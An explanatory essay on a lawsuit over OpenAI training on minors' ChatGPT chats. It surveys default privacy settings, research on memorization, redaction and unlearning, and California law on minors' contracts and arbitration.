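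Photos get no special exclusion from training either. ChatGPT for Teens reminds users to be careful before they upload private or sensitive images. OpenAI's example is a reminder to check a photo of handwritten math notes for sensitive information. The reminder may stop some uploads, but OpenAI does not say that it keeps the photos out of training if the teenager uploads them anyway.

By contrast, OpenAI handles selfies for age checks quite strictly. A girl who proves her age through Persona sends the selfie to Persona, which deletes it within seven days, and OpenAI never receives it. If she sends ChatGPT a selfie to ask about her skin, OpenAI receives and stores the photo and may train on it unless she has opted out.

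### How the setting has changed since 2023

ChatGPT launched in November 2022 without a switch to turn off training on users' conversations. OpenAI added one in April 2023, but users who turned off training on new conversations also had to stop ChatGPT from saving them in the sidebar. Beebom, a technology site, called this punitive. It also pointed out that users could keep their chat history if they opted out through a separate privacy portal, which OpenAI did little to publicise.

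In April 2024, OpenAI separated the training setting from the chat history setting, so that users could opt out of training and keep their history. TechRadar's *Your ChatGPT data automatically trains its AI models* reports that the training setting, now called "Improve the model for everyone", was on by default for free and paying Plus users. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) explains that, by December 2024, OpenAI excluded Enterprise, Team and Edu customers' data from training unless they opted in.

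On September 29, 2025, OpenAI launched parental controls that let parents opt a teenager out of training (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). An opt-out only makes sense if training was already allowed. A screenshot in the announcement also shows the training setting switched on, but it is weak evidence of the default at that time, because it shows image generation switched off, and OpenAI now lists image generation as on by default.

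Both Hawaii children opened their accounts after this, in early 2026. If their mother had known about the accounts and the children had accepted an invitation, she could have turned training off from the first day. OpenAI may use this in its defense, and the plaintiffs could reply that an optional control doesn't help a parent who has never heard of it.

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that its models improve "when you share your content with us". The current help page changes this to "when you allow your content to be used to train our models" and adds that a parent may manage the setting for a linked teenager. The new wording is clearer because it mentions training directly, but "allow" is a generous description of a default that includes people who have never opened the settings.

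A 13-year-old who reads the switch's label, "Improve the model for everyone," learns the benefit but not that OpenAI would train on her conversations. A label such as "Let OpenAI train on my chats" would be easier to understand, and more people would probably turn the switch off.

### Other companies' defaults for minors

Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). They found that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and that four appeared to include children's chats.

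The companies differed more in how they treated minors. Microsoft said it collected data from users under 18 but did not use it to build language models. Google said it would train on teenagers' data if they opted in. Anthropic didn't allow anyone under 18 to open an account, but it didn't require users to prove their age.

These were the companies' positions in 2025, and some may have changed since. Anthropic, for example, began training on consumer chats only in the autumn of that year. A policy shows only what a company has promised. Microsoft and Google also face the same difficulty as OpenAI with children who lie about their age. Still, Microsoft's policy suggests that a large company can offer a competitive chatbot without training on the chats of users it knows to be minors.

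### Whether training should be on by default

OpenAI argues that training on users' conversations makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer by exposing them to real problems. This is plausible for teenagers too, who write differently from adults and ask about different things. A model trained on few of their conversations might give them worse answers.

The argument is most persuasive for rare and serious conversations. Suppose that one teenage conversation in 1,000 shows signs of an eating disorder, and that only 5% of teenagers ever change a privacy setting. Out of a million teenage conversations, 1,000 would show these signs. About 950 of them would be eligible for training if it were on by default, and about 50 if it were off. Those 50 would also come from an unusual group, the teenagers who chose to opt in. The numbers are invented, but the default could easily make this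 much difference to what OpenAI can learn from.

OpenAI could instead get such examples by asking teenagers and their parents for permission, paying clinicians to write realistic conversations, or generating synthetic ones. These methods would cost more and might work less well. But needing a few hundred carefully handled conversations about eating disorders is a poor reason to make every teenager's selfies and arguments with their parents eligible for training as well.

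Opting out takes a few taps and no longer means losing chat history, and a linked parent can do it for a teenager. This is a fair defense of the current default for an adult who reads privacy settings, but a much weaker one for a 13-year-old, who may not know what training is and whose parents may not know that she has an account. The opt-out also doesn't apply to earlier conversations, so a family that discovers the setting after eight months can't exclude the chats from those months.

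OpenAI's other practices make the default harder to defend. It leaves business and school workspaces out of training unless they opt in, so it evidently can improve its models without training on every conversation it holds. It also already changes other defaults by age, applying content safeguards and removing advertising when it predicts that a user is under 18.

OpenAI could use the same age prediction to turn training off by default for users it predicts are minors. OpenAI would lose some data from adults mistaken for minors, but the mistake would affect those adults very little because they could turn training back on. Some minors would still be mistaken for adults, and OpenAI would go on training on their chats, as it can now.

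## What research shows about personal details in trained models

If OpenAI trained a model on the Hawaii daughter's questions about her weight, that model probably could not repeat them. Models mainly reproduce text that occurs many times in their training data, and an outsider usually cannot detect a detail that one user mentioned once. But recent experiments have recovered personal details from models trained on chats, and even a tiny risk per conversation matters when a company collects conversations from millions of people.

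### When a model has memorized something

Suppose a teenager mentions her four-digit locker code in a chat. A model that never trained on the chat gives each correct digit a probability of about 1 in 10, so it would write the whole code about once in 10,000 tries. If training raised the probability of each digit to 90%, the model would write the code about 66% of the time (0.9⁴) when given the right preceding text. Memorization is this kind of increase in the probability of a particular piece of text, beyond what the model could predict from general knowledge. A model can complete "my mom makes me clean my" with "room" without having memorized anybody's chat.

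In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that language models could reproduce passages from their training data, including some that appeared there only once. Milad Nasr and colleagues first reported in 2023 that they had recovered training data from commercial models. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes the method used by Nasr's team as partly reversing the training that makes a model behave like an assistant.

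These studies showed that models can leak training data, but couldn't easily explain why a model retained one passage and not another. Many later researchers have planted invented details in the training data so that they know what each model saw and how often.

### Repetition, size and timing

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English text. They inserted book passages, biographies and chats into this text and randomly chose how many times each would appear, from 0 to 256.

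Repetition strongly affected how much the models retained. Someone who already knew most of a biography could almost always get the missing details from the larger model trained on the smaller collection if the biography had appeared 16 times in that collection. Someone who knew only the person's name did much worse. The larger model retained text after fewer repetitions than the smaller one, and models retained less when they trained on more text overall.

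This fits the way training works, because one example moves the weights very slightly and later examples may move them back, while a repeated example pushes them the same way many times. Timing matters for a similar reason. When Wei and colleagues inserted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained it. Text inserted only in the last quarter was easier to recover than text spread throughout training.

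The chats were harder to exploit than the biographies. Given a username, the models did little better than chance at choosing that user's traits from ten descriptions. When they instead had to choose the username that matched a description, their best result was 34%, for chats repeated 64 times, compared with 10% by chance. So a model can link a person to a chat even when one way of asking doesn't reveal the link.

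These findings suggest that a model is less likely to memorize a chat that a ChatGPT user sends once than text that is repeated in the training data. But they also suggest a higher risk for chats used in post-training, because post-training comes last, its datasets are much smaller than the collections in this experiment, and OpenAI's models are presumably far larger than 8 billion weights.

### How often a detail has to appear

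Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It is probably the closest publicly studied equivalent to what OpenAI does with chats.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models. Each detail appeared between 1 and 50 times, and training went through the whole set three times. Of the details that appeared ten times, the researchers recovered 88% from Gemma-2 and 64% from Llama 3.2, but almost none from Gemma-3. Of those that appeared 50 times, they recovered 62% from Gemma-3. When they varied how often the same 50 details appeared in Gemma-2's fine-tuning data, they recovered none at one appearance, 36% at five and 98% at 50.

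The researchers recovered no details that appeared only once in training. That is reassuring, but 150 attempts (50 details in three training runs) are too few to rule out a small risk. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, by the usual rule of dividing 3 by the number of attempts. When Noor and colleagues let the models answer ten times instead of once, they recovered from Gemma-3 a few details that had appeared once or twice, at a rate of about 0.2%. Some of these may have been lucky guesses. Still, if a company trained on a million such details, a rate of 0.01% would leave 100 recoverable.

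A child may also mention a secret more often than she realises. A girl who asks about her skin every week for eight months has raised it about 35 times. Her wording would vary, but Wei and colleagues found that models could also reveal details from biographies they had seen only in paraphrase. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that passages the model memorized shared many more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data than comparable passages it did not memorize.

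The best protection in Noor and colleagues' experiment was differential privacy, a training method that limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise. The researchers recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts on models trained this way, but the method also made the models worse. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma-2's accuracy fell from about 87% to 74%.

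### Whether the secret is in the question or the reply

Researchers at OpenAI have found that how often a detail appears can matter much less than where it appears. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 20 billion weights on bank customers' messages. They added 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit reference code, and tested two versions of the data. Both versions trained the model to write the code in its reply, but the customer's message also contained the code in only one of them. In the other, the researchers had blanked it out of the message.

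They then hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. Their score, which they call exposure, is

log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank)

A code ranked first scores about 13.3, and one ranked in the middle scores 1. When the message had contained the code, the median score stayed below 1.2 (a rank of about 4,350) even after 64 appearances, but when it had not, the median reached the maximum of about 13.3 by 16 appearances. The same team found a similar gap with codes in screenshots.

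The likely explanation is that a model can copy a code it can see, so training does little to store it. A child's secret would usually belong to this safer group, since she types it herself and the reply only repeats it. But a filter could increase memorization if it removed a detail from her message and missed it in the reply. Training would then teach the model to produce the detail without seeing it, the condition that led to the most memorization here. A reply that draws on a saved memory might have the same effect if the training example left the memory out.

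OpenAI has an interest in this result, but an academic group also found limited leakage from inputs. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) used real German hospital records in which people's names appeared only in the text the model read, never in the answers it learned to write. Given the preceding text and a name's first letter, a small model produced the right name 91 times after fine-tuning, up from 25 before. Both totals covered only 15 different names, from more than 26,000 records. How often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers extracted it.

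So the risk from a child's own messages seems low, but it isn't zero. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating their result as a privacy guarantee and note that facts about a person may behave differently from random codes.

### An experiment with medical and legal chats

Furukawa and Oprea's own experiment is the closest to what the Hawaii complaint describes. They took medical and legal questions posted on Reddit, extended each into a conversation with a chatbot, and gave the users invented personal details. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the conversations and tried to recover particular users' details from it. For the medical chats, the table shows how often the correct detail was among the model's 50 best guesses when the researchers supplied only the user's name.

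| Detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |

The first column matters because many email addresses follow from a person's name, and some cities are common guesses. About half of the successes with email addresses would have happened anyway. Allowing fifty guesses is also generous, since an outsider wouldn't know which one was right. Furukawa and Oprea also made sure the details appeared in the chatbot's replies and repeated them across conversations, both of which make memorization more likely.

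Larger models leaked more. In a test that gave the model a summary of the user's symptoms and counted only its five best guesses, fine-tuning increased email recovery by about 5 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 14 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning also increased recovery from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model.

These experiments mostly measured names, codes and contact details. A worry about weight is different because millions of people share it. A model that writes about such a worry exposes nobody unless something connects the worry to a particular child, so much of the risk depends on what a company removes before training.

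### What automated redaction catches and misses

OpenAI says it reduces the personal information in chats before training on them. Redaction software can remove names or phone numbers much more easily than ordinary facts that identify someone only when combined.

Suppose a girl writes: "I'm Kayla, I'm 12 and the only girl on the wrestling team at Lakeside Middle. We moved here from Guam in March, and I'm scared of Friday's weigh-in." A filter that works as intended might leave: "I'm NAME, I'm 12 and the only girl on the wrestling team at SCHOOL. We moved here from Guam in March, and I'm scared of Friday's weigh-in."

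Her classmates would recognise her at once. A stranger who knew the town could also get close. If the town has 2,000 girls aged 12 and 1 in 50 wrestles, 40 remain. If 1 in 100 girls moved there that spring, and moving has nothing to do with wrestling, the expected number who fit both facts is 0.4. Kayla is therefore probably the only one, even before the stranger considers Guam. (The girl and the numbers are invented.)

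*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes an attempt to anonymize participants' chats for publication. The researchers could easily replace addresses, but they found that a career timeline might still identify someone even without names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues built a language-model agent that identified people from pseudonymous profiles and conversations with high precision, matching what would take a human investigator hours.

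Current tools also miss many plain identifiers. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) compares tools for removing names from criminal cases, including one its researchers developed. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) checks transcripts that a tutoring provider had already redacted with Microsoft's Presidio. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports much better results for a tool called GLiNER, but on synthetic text.

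| Tool | Text | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Criminal cases | Missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases | *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* |
| Microsoft Presidio | Criminal cases | Missed at least one name in 71.3% of cases | *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* |
| OpenAI's GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | Criminal cases | Missed at least one name in 22.8% of cases | *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* |
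| Microsoft Presidio | Math tutoring | Missed personal details in 201 messages, including 159 names | *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* |
| Microsoft Presidio | Medical and legal chats | Left nearly half of location mentions unmasked | Furukawa and Oprea |
| GLiNER | Synthetic benchmarks | Caught about 90% to 98% of personal information | *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* |

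The figures for criminal cases and synthetic text are less contradictory than they look. If a tool catches 95% of names and a document contains 20, it has about a 64% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Several months of a child's chats could easily contain that many names.

Presidio also missed 23 grade levels, 8 ages and 2 schools in the tutoring transcripts. The provider's list of categories hadn't included age, so the filter wasn't set to look for it. Presidio also flagged text it shouldn't have. More than 90% of the items it marked as phone numbers were something else, probably because math lessons contain so many numbers.

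These rates may not apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI could use a stronger filter internally than the one it released, or combine several. OpenAI (2026) also notes in the model card for Privacy Filter that the labels in a test dataset can be wrong, so some apparent errors are not errors. But *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation across 32 benchmarks, reports that the filter scored only 0.559 out of 1 on one of them, compared with 0.438 for Presidio.

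A trained model could reveal Kayla's secret only if the filter missed identifying details and the model memorized them. A contractor reading the same chat could recognise her from those details even if the model never memorized them. So for most children, the people and systems that handle the stored text probably pose a greater risk of exposure than the trained model does.

### Testing whether a chat was in the training data

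A family could test the finished model to try to prove that OpenAI trained on a chat. Researchers call this membership inference. The simplest test measures the error that training reduces, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the text. If the error is lower for a girl's exact sentence than for similar sentences the model never trained on, that is some evidence that it trained on hers.

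Researchers often measure such tests by the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it, so 50% is no better than guessing. In Wei and colleagues' largest model, trained on the larger collection, the tests achieved about 52% to 58% for text that had appeared once and about 95% or better for text that had appeared 64 times or more.

A result near 55% is almost useless for deciding whether a particular chat was in the training data. Suppose that OpenAI trained on 1% of eligible chats, and that a test flags 10% of the chats it trained on and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 chats, the test would correctly flag 10 and wrongly flag 495, so a flagged chat would have only about a 2% chance of having been in the training data. The test's 10% and 5% rates are invented, but they are slightly better than Wei and colleagues' results for text that appeared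 once.

Some published tests also look better than they are. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) explains that many evaluations separate training texts from outside texts by date, so a test can succeed by detecting newer topics. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) considers these tests as court evidence and finds that their signals come mostly from wording and the type of text.

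*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) argues that a model can reproduce a text word for word without having been explicitly trained on it. If a model completed "why does everything make me" with "angry", that would not show it was trained on the Hawaii daughter's conversations. It would be strong evidence if the model produced a long random code that she had typed only into ChatGPT.

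The plaintiffs would also have trouble running these tests, which generally require the probabilities the model gives to each token, but ChatGPT shows users only the finished text. The plaintiffs would need access to the right version of the model and to similar messages that OpenAI definitely hadn't trained on.

OpenAI could have trained on a chat without the model retaining anything detectable, and this is probably the most common outcome for a chat that appears only once in the training data. No test of the model can distinguish such a chat from one OpenAI never used, so the plaintiffs would probably need OpenAI's training records to establish whether it was used.

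### What deletion can undo

Deleting a chat doesn't change a model already trained on it, so the surest way to remove the chat's influence is to retrain the model without it. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the computing cost of one training run for a large model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. If OpenAI used the chat only in post-training, it could restart from the pre-trained model, which should cost much less. Even so, OpenAI is unlikely to do this for one family.

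Researchers have developed unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it is less likely to produce chosen text, while trying to preserve everything else. Wei and colleagues tested three methods on biographies and book passages that had appeared 256 times in the training data. None made the model behave as if it had never been trained on the chosen text while leaving the rest intact. All three also damaged the model's ability to reproduce similar text that the researchers wanted to keep.

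Szep and colleagues tested another unlearning method on their hospital records. It reduced the average number of names they could extract, from about 46 to 29 over several training runs, though the results varied a lot between runs. Even the best methods they tried, including differential privacy, reduced this kind of direct leakage by only about 40%.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes models, offers a reason for the side effects. A model often reproduces memorized text using the same components it uses for language in general, so weakening its ability to reproduce that text tends to weaken its general language ability too.

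Some apparent successes also disappear under closer testing. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, warn that standard tests miss knowledge that resurfaces when someone paraphrases the question or asks it indirectly, though their own method achieved a better balance than earlier ones. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) describes the same weakness with rephrased questions and role-play. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, conclude that tests of a model alone can't yet establish that information is gone from connected systems, such as memory, or that it stays gone after later updates.

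Unlearning also requires a company to know what to remove. If OpenAI has separated a chat from the girl's account, it may not be able to match her request to anything in its training data. If it has deleted every copy of the chat, it no longer has the text that most unlearning methods need.

Unlearning would remove little for most chats that appear only once in the training data, because the model probably couldn't reproduce them anyway. It also wouldn't address the family's main objection, that OpenAI used the chats without valid permission. Regulators have sometimes responded to that kind of objection by ordering a company to delete the model itself.

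## Whether a minor can agree to the use of the data under California law

In the family's lawsuit, whether OpenAI had valid permission to train on the Hawaii children's chats depends on California's rules about minors' contracts. Under Family Code section 6700, a minor can make most contracts as an adult can. Section 6710, which Justia's *California Family Code Section 6710-6713* (2010) reproduces, lets the minor cancel ("disaffirm") the contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterward. Lawyers call such a contract voidable because it binds until the minor cancels it.

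The family argues that ChatGPT's terms are void for everyone under 18. A void contract never had legal effect, so nobody needs to cancel it.

### The argument in steps

The family relies on two statutes, both of which Bot Mutiny quotes from the complaint. Their argument seems to run as follows:

1. When a child clicks "Continue", no parent has agreed to anything. Under Civil Code section 1568.5, a minor's statement that a parent consented "shall not be considered to be consent".
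2. The child therefore accepts the terms alone, and Family Code section 6701 limits what a child can agree to alone. A minor cannot "give a delegation of power" or make a contract about personal property outside the minor's "immediate possession or control".
3. ChatGPT's terms are a contract of this kind, because they let OpenAI use the child's data.
4. A contract that falls under section 6701 is void from the start.
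5. The permission to train and the arbitration clause belong to that contract, so they are void too.
6. OpenAI therefore took the data without valid permission and should give up what it gained.

The plaintiffs call this application of the law "straightforward", but say that nobody has asked California's courts to apply these statutes to an AI company before. They have good authority for saying that contracts under section 6701 are void, but much less for saying that section 6701 covers ChatGPT's terms.

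### When a child says that a parent agreed

Section 1568.5 began as a response to Facebook's terms, which once had users under 18 state that a parent also agreed to Facebook's use of their activity in advertising. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 891 (Cunningham)* (2021), quotes the bill's sponsor, a children's advocacy group, comparing this to a permission slip that the child signs. The bill had no known opposition and passed the Assembly 74 to 0. *Social media platforms must get direct parental consent for minors* (Russell, 2021) gives its effective date as January 1, 2022, which was before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

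The statute is narrower than Russell's headline, though. The text in Counsel Stack's *California Civil Code § 1568.5* (2021) is a single sentence that applies only "for purposes of this chapter", meaning the chapter on consent to contracts. It sets no penalty and does not require anyone to contact a parent.

If a judge disregards a child's claim that her mother agreed, the terms may simply be a contract that the child made alone. Section 6700 allows most such contracts, so the terms would be voidable. The family could still win the declaration it wants about how OpenAI obtains parental consent, which looks like the strongest part of the case. But to show that the terms are void, the family would have to rely on section 6701.

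### Whether a chat is property outside the child's control

The most important precedent goes against the family. In *C.M.D. v. Facebook, Inc.*, a group of children sued Facebook for using their names and likenesses in advertisements, and argued that section 6701 made their consent void. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers both California and Hawaii, rejected that argument on October 30, 2015.

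The judges held that a minor delegates power by appointing an agent to act on the minor's behalf and for the minor's benefit. Facebook had used the children's names for its own benefit, so it was not their agent. The same reasoning would probably defeat the delegation argument against OpenAI, because stressing that OpenAI trained on the chats for its own profit would weaken the family's claim that OpenAI was the children's agent.

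The property argument has slightly more support. In *I.B. v. Facebook*, children bought credits for online games, and one spent more than $1,000 on his parents' debit card without permission. *Minors' Suit Over Facebook Credits Survives in Part* (Balasubramani, 2012) explains that on October 25, 2012, a federal trial judge found no delegation of power but allowed the property argument to proceed because the money was outside the children's possession or control.

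A 12-year-old's messages are her own words and stay on her phone until she sends them, so they are not much like her parents' debit card. But the family also has to show that the messages are property at all. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), the Ninth Circuit asked whether an interest can be precisely defined, whether someone can control it exclusively, and whether the owner has a legitimate claim to that exclusive control, and held that an internet domain name qualified. A selfie fits this test fairly well because it is a particular file and the girl who took it normally owns the copyright. The fact that she worries about acne fits poorly, since nobody can own a fact and her mother may know it too.

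These two requirements are also hard to meet together, because evidence that the selfie belonged to the daughter makes it harder for the family to argue that it was outside her control when she uploaded it.

The family's best answer is probably that the daughter clicked "Continue" before she had typed anything, so she gave permission over words and photos that didn't exist yet. The judges in *C.M.D.* read the property rule as a way to stop minors from contracting away future rights, which helps the family. But they held that Facebook's permission did not involve such rights, even though Facebook's program reportedly spread each new "like" from a child to the child's friends. The family could reply that Facebook can stop showing an advertisement, while OpenAI cannot easily remove a chat's influence from a trained model. It is uncertain whether a court would think this difference matters under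 section 6701.

The argument would also apply to most other online services, because they store what their users type or upload. If that were enough to void their terms, hardly anyone under 18 could validly agree to the terms of an email account or a photo app, and the general rule in section 6700 would have little effect online. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to Balasubramani's post, warned that this kind of reasoning would force websites either to remain permanently open to class actions or to verify everyone's age. He noted that courts had mostly found ways to avoid imposing that choice.

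The Ninth Circuit's decision in *C.M.D.* is unpublished, so it does not bind later judges. It also predates section 1568.5, but that section does not change what counts as property. On the available rulings, the family seems more likely to lose than win its argument that the terms are void.

### What changes if the terms are only voidable

If section 6701 does apply, the family would not need to show that the minor disaffirmed the contract, because the California Supreme Court held in 1947, under an earlier version of the statute, that such a contract "is void and requires no act of disaffirmance."

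Whether the terms are void or merely voidable matters most for class members who are now adults. Void terms never needed to be cancelled, but if the terms are voidable, each of them had to cancel within a reasonable time after turning 18. A 21-year-old who still uses ChatGPT every day would have a weak argument that they did.

Continued use could also weaken the two Hawaii children's case. In *C.M.D.*, the judges held that the children suing Facebook had not cancelled their contract with it, because they kept using the site after they sued. In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc.*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on April 13, 2026, three mothers had sued an education company over data about their children. They wrote in their complaint that they "use IXL platforms", and the judges treated the present tense as a binding admission. The judges sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether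 the families had ratified the terms by continuing to use the service after learning about them.

It is unclear whether the Hawaii children have stopped using ChatGPT. If they still use it, that weakens their fallback argument that the lawsuit itself cancelled the terms.

A false age probably matters less. The plaintiffs call section 6701 a strict liability rule, which would apply regardless of what the company knew or what the child typed. The section, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*, has no exception for children who lie. Even when a contract is only voidable, a minor who lied may still be able to cancel it. In *Williams v. Moon Active*, a 2025 case about a mobile game, a pop-up had asked the girl to confirm that she was over 18, but the judge still treated her as a minor who could cancel.

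A lie about age could still affect the money a minor could recover, because unjust enrichment depends partly on fairness. OpenAI could argue that someone who deceived it should not share in its profits. The daughter can answer that she twice told ChatGPT her real age. Her brother was 16, so he had no need to lie.

### Whether a judge or an arbitrator decides

A court may first have to decide whether it can hear the case. Many companies' terms contain an arbitration clause that includes a delegation clause, which gives the arbitrator the power to decide whether the arbitration clause is valid. Under *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, judges treat the delegation clause as a separate contract. A challenge to the whole agreement must usually go to the arbitrator, and the judge hears only a challenge to the delegation clause itself.

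This is awkward for a minor who argues that the entire contract is invalid, and courts have disagreed about it. In *J.R. v. Electronic Arts* (2024), a boy cancelled the whole user agreement for the game *Apex Legends*. The company argued that an arbitrator should decide whether he had succeeded, but a California appeals court sided with the boy, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports. On December 9, 2025, the federal judge in *Williams* ruled the other way. Maatman, Anderson and Bjork (2025), in *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*, explain that the girl's lawyers had cancelled "all contracts" with the company, while the boy had cancelled "any" contract. That difference in wording is a weak reason for opposite outcomes, and lawyers for the Hawaii children would be wise to challenge any delegation clause specifically.

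The family also has an argument that was unavailable to a minor whose contract was only voidable. Judges, rather than arbitrators, decide whether a contract was ever made, and the family can argue that a void contract was never made. OpenAI could answer that section 6701 concerns whether a contract is valid, rather than whether one was made. In *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006), the Supreme Court sent to arbitration a claim that a contract was void for illegality, but it left open what happens when the signer lacked the mental capacity to agree. A child's legal incapacity falls somewhere between illegality and mental incapacity.

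OpenAI's terms have in the past left disputes about enforceability to the courts of San Francisco. If the version the children accepted does the same, a judge rather than an arbitrator will decide whether the arbitration clause binds them.

Companies have recently won several cases about children's data, mainly because a parent had accepted the terms. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) sent a family's data claims against the gaming company Roblox to arbitration on February 11. The parents had created accounts and supervised their daughter's use, and she had kept playing for months after they sued. On May 14, another federal judge in California sent six children's claims against Roku, a maker of streaming devices, to arbitration. National Law Review's *Click, Agree, and Your Kids Are Bound* (2026) explains that the children had not accepted any terms themselves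 but had watched shows through accounts their parents set up.

Nobody has reported that the Hawaii mother opened an account for either child or accepted OpenAI's terms for them. If she did neither, her case is closer to *Shanahan*, in which the Ninth Circuit refused to let schools agree to arbitration on parents' behalf. Amazon also failed to force arbitration of children's claims about Alexa recordings, according to a list of related cases in *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?* on Eric Goldman's blog.

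The Ninth Circuit is also considering whether children who allegedly gambled with Roblox's virtual currency agreed to arbitrate with the owner of a gambling site, and it may rule soon. The owner wants a trial on that question. Law360's *9th Circ. Doubts Kids Agreed To Arb. Roblox Gambling Claims* reports that at a hearing in October 2026 the judges sounded doubtful that the children had agreed, and that one asked whether the owner wanted 9-year-olds to testify about entering a contract. Judges' questions at a hearing don't reliably predict their decision.

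Other families' wins against Roblox are less useful here. Claims Journal's *Roblox Wants Deluge of Child Sex Abuse Cases Moved Out of Court* (2026) reports that several judges have kept sexual exploitation claims in court. But according to The Capitol Forum's *Judge Denies Roblox’s Motion to Compel Arbitration in 10-Year-Old’s Alleged Kidnapping Case* (2026), at least one of those rulings rests on a federal law about sexual assault and harassment, which wouldn't help a family suing over data. Claims Journal also reports that Meta and Snap chose not to enforce their arbitration clauses in similar cases. OpenAI could do the same, especially if it expects to win on section 6701 and wants a public ruling that covers everyone.

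### Whether a Hawaii family can use California law

Under OpenAI's terms, California law applies, but the family can't comfortably rely on a clause in a contract it calls void. Without that clause, a court would compare the interests of the states involved. California has an obvious interest because OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

Courts have applied California's contract rules to families in other states. The parents in *Shanahan* lived in Kansas. The children in *C.M.D.* sued under an Illinois law on publicity rights, as *Court Rules That Kids Can Be Bound By Facebook's Member Agreement* explains on Eric Goldman's blog, but the judges used California's Family Code to decide whether the children had consented. The two Hawaii children can probably rely on California's rules too.

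A nationwide class is harder to get approved. Most states treat a minor's contract as voidable, and few have anything like section 6701, so the choice of state law could decide the case for a teenager in Ohio. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit threw out a nationwide class under California's consumer laws, partly because other states had their own interest in deciding how to protect their residents. The judge in this case could approve a class limited to California, but neither named plaintiff would belong to it, so the lawyers would need to find a child from California to be the named plaintiff.

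*I.B. v. Facebook* offers the plaintiffs some hope. Fortune (2015) reports that in March 2015 the judge allowed a nationwide class of children to seek changes to how Facebook handled minors' purchases. Courthouse News' *Child Class Certified Against Facebook* reports that the children relied on the California Family Code. But the judge didn't let them seek refunds as a group, because the amounts would vary from child to child. According to *Refunds for Minors, Parents, and Guardians for Purchases of Facebook Credits*, the court approved a settlement on May 26, 2016, so no appeals court ruled on whether those purchases were void.

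The class in the Hawaii suit could similarly end up able to seek a declaration about the terms but not money. The request for a payment per token may be partly meant to avoid this, since a formula can be used to calculate amounts that vary.

### Why the plaintiffs might prefer contract law

Privacy statutes only partly fit these facts. The main federal law on children's data covers only those under 13, and families cannot sue under it. According to the Senate committee's summary, California's consumer privacy law requires a business to get permission before selling the data of someone it knows is under 16. Training a model, however, is not obviously a sale. California's wiretapping law offers fixed damages, but it mainly targets outsiders who listen in, and the children were talking to OpenAI's own product.

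Section 6701 covers everyone under 18. To rely on it, the plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI knew a child's age, broke a promise or caused any harm. It also gives them a way to challenge the arbitration clause, which a privacy claim would not.

The plaintiffs' case depends almost entirely on one untested reading of an old statute. If the judge rejects that reading, they would have to ask to add other claims or rely on the right to cancel, which suits two children much better than a class of millions.

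### Whether unjust enrichment requires proof of training

If the contract argument succeeds, OpenAI loses the permission its terms gave it, but that doesn't by itself make its use of the data unlawful or entitle anyone to money. The plaintiffs therefore also claim unjust enrichment. California courts generally reject such a claim when a valid contract covers the same subject, so the plaintiffs also need the terms to be void or cancelled for this claim.

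They do not need to show that the children lost money. In a 2020 case about Facebook's tracking of logged-out users, the Ninth Circuit held that California law can entitle people to profits a company earned unjustly from their data, even without a matching loss. The comparison is imperfect because those users alleged that Facebook had tracked them secretly, while the Hawaii children sent their messages to ChatGPT on purpose.

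The plaintiffs could also succeed without proving training, by showing that OpenAI otherwise benefited from the chats. But that benefit would be hard to value, and OpenAI could ask the court to subtract the value of the free homework help the children received. To win a large share of the company, the plaintiffs would almost certainly have to prove training, though only for the class as a whole.

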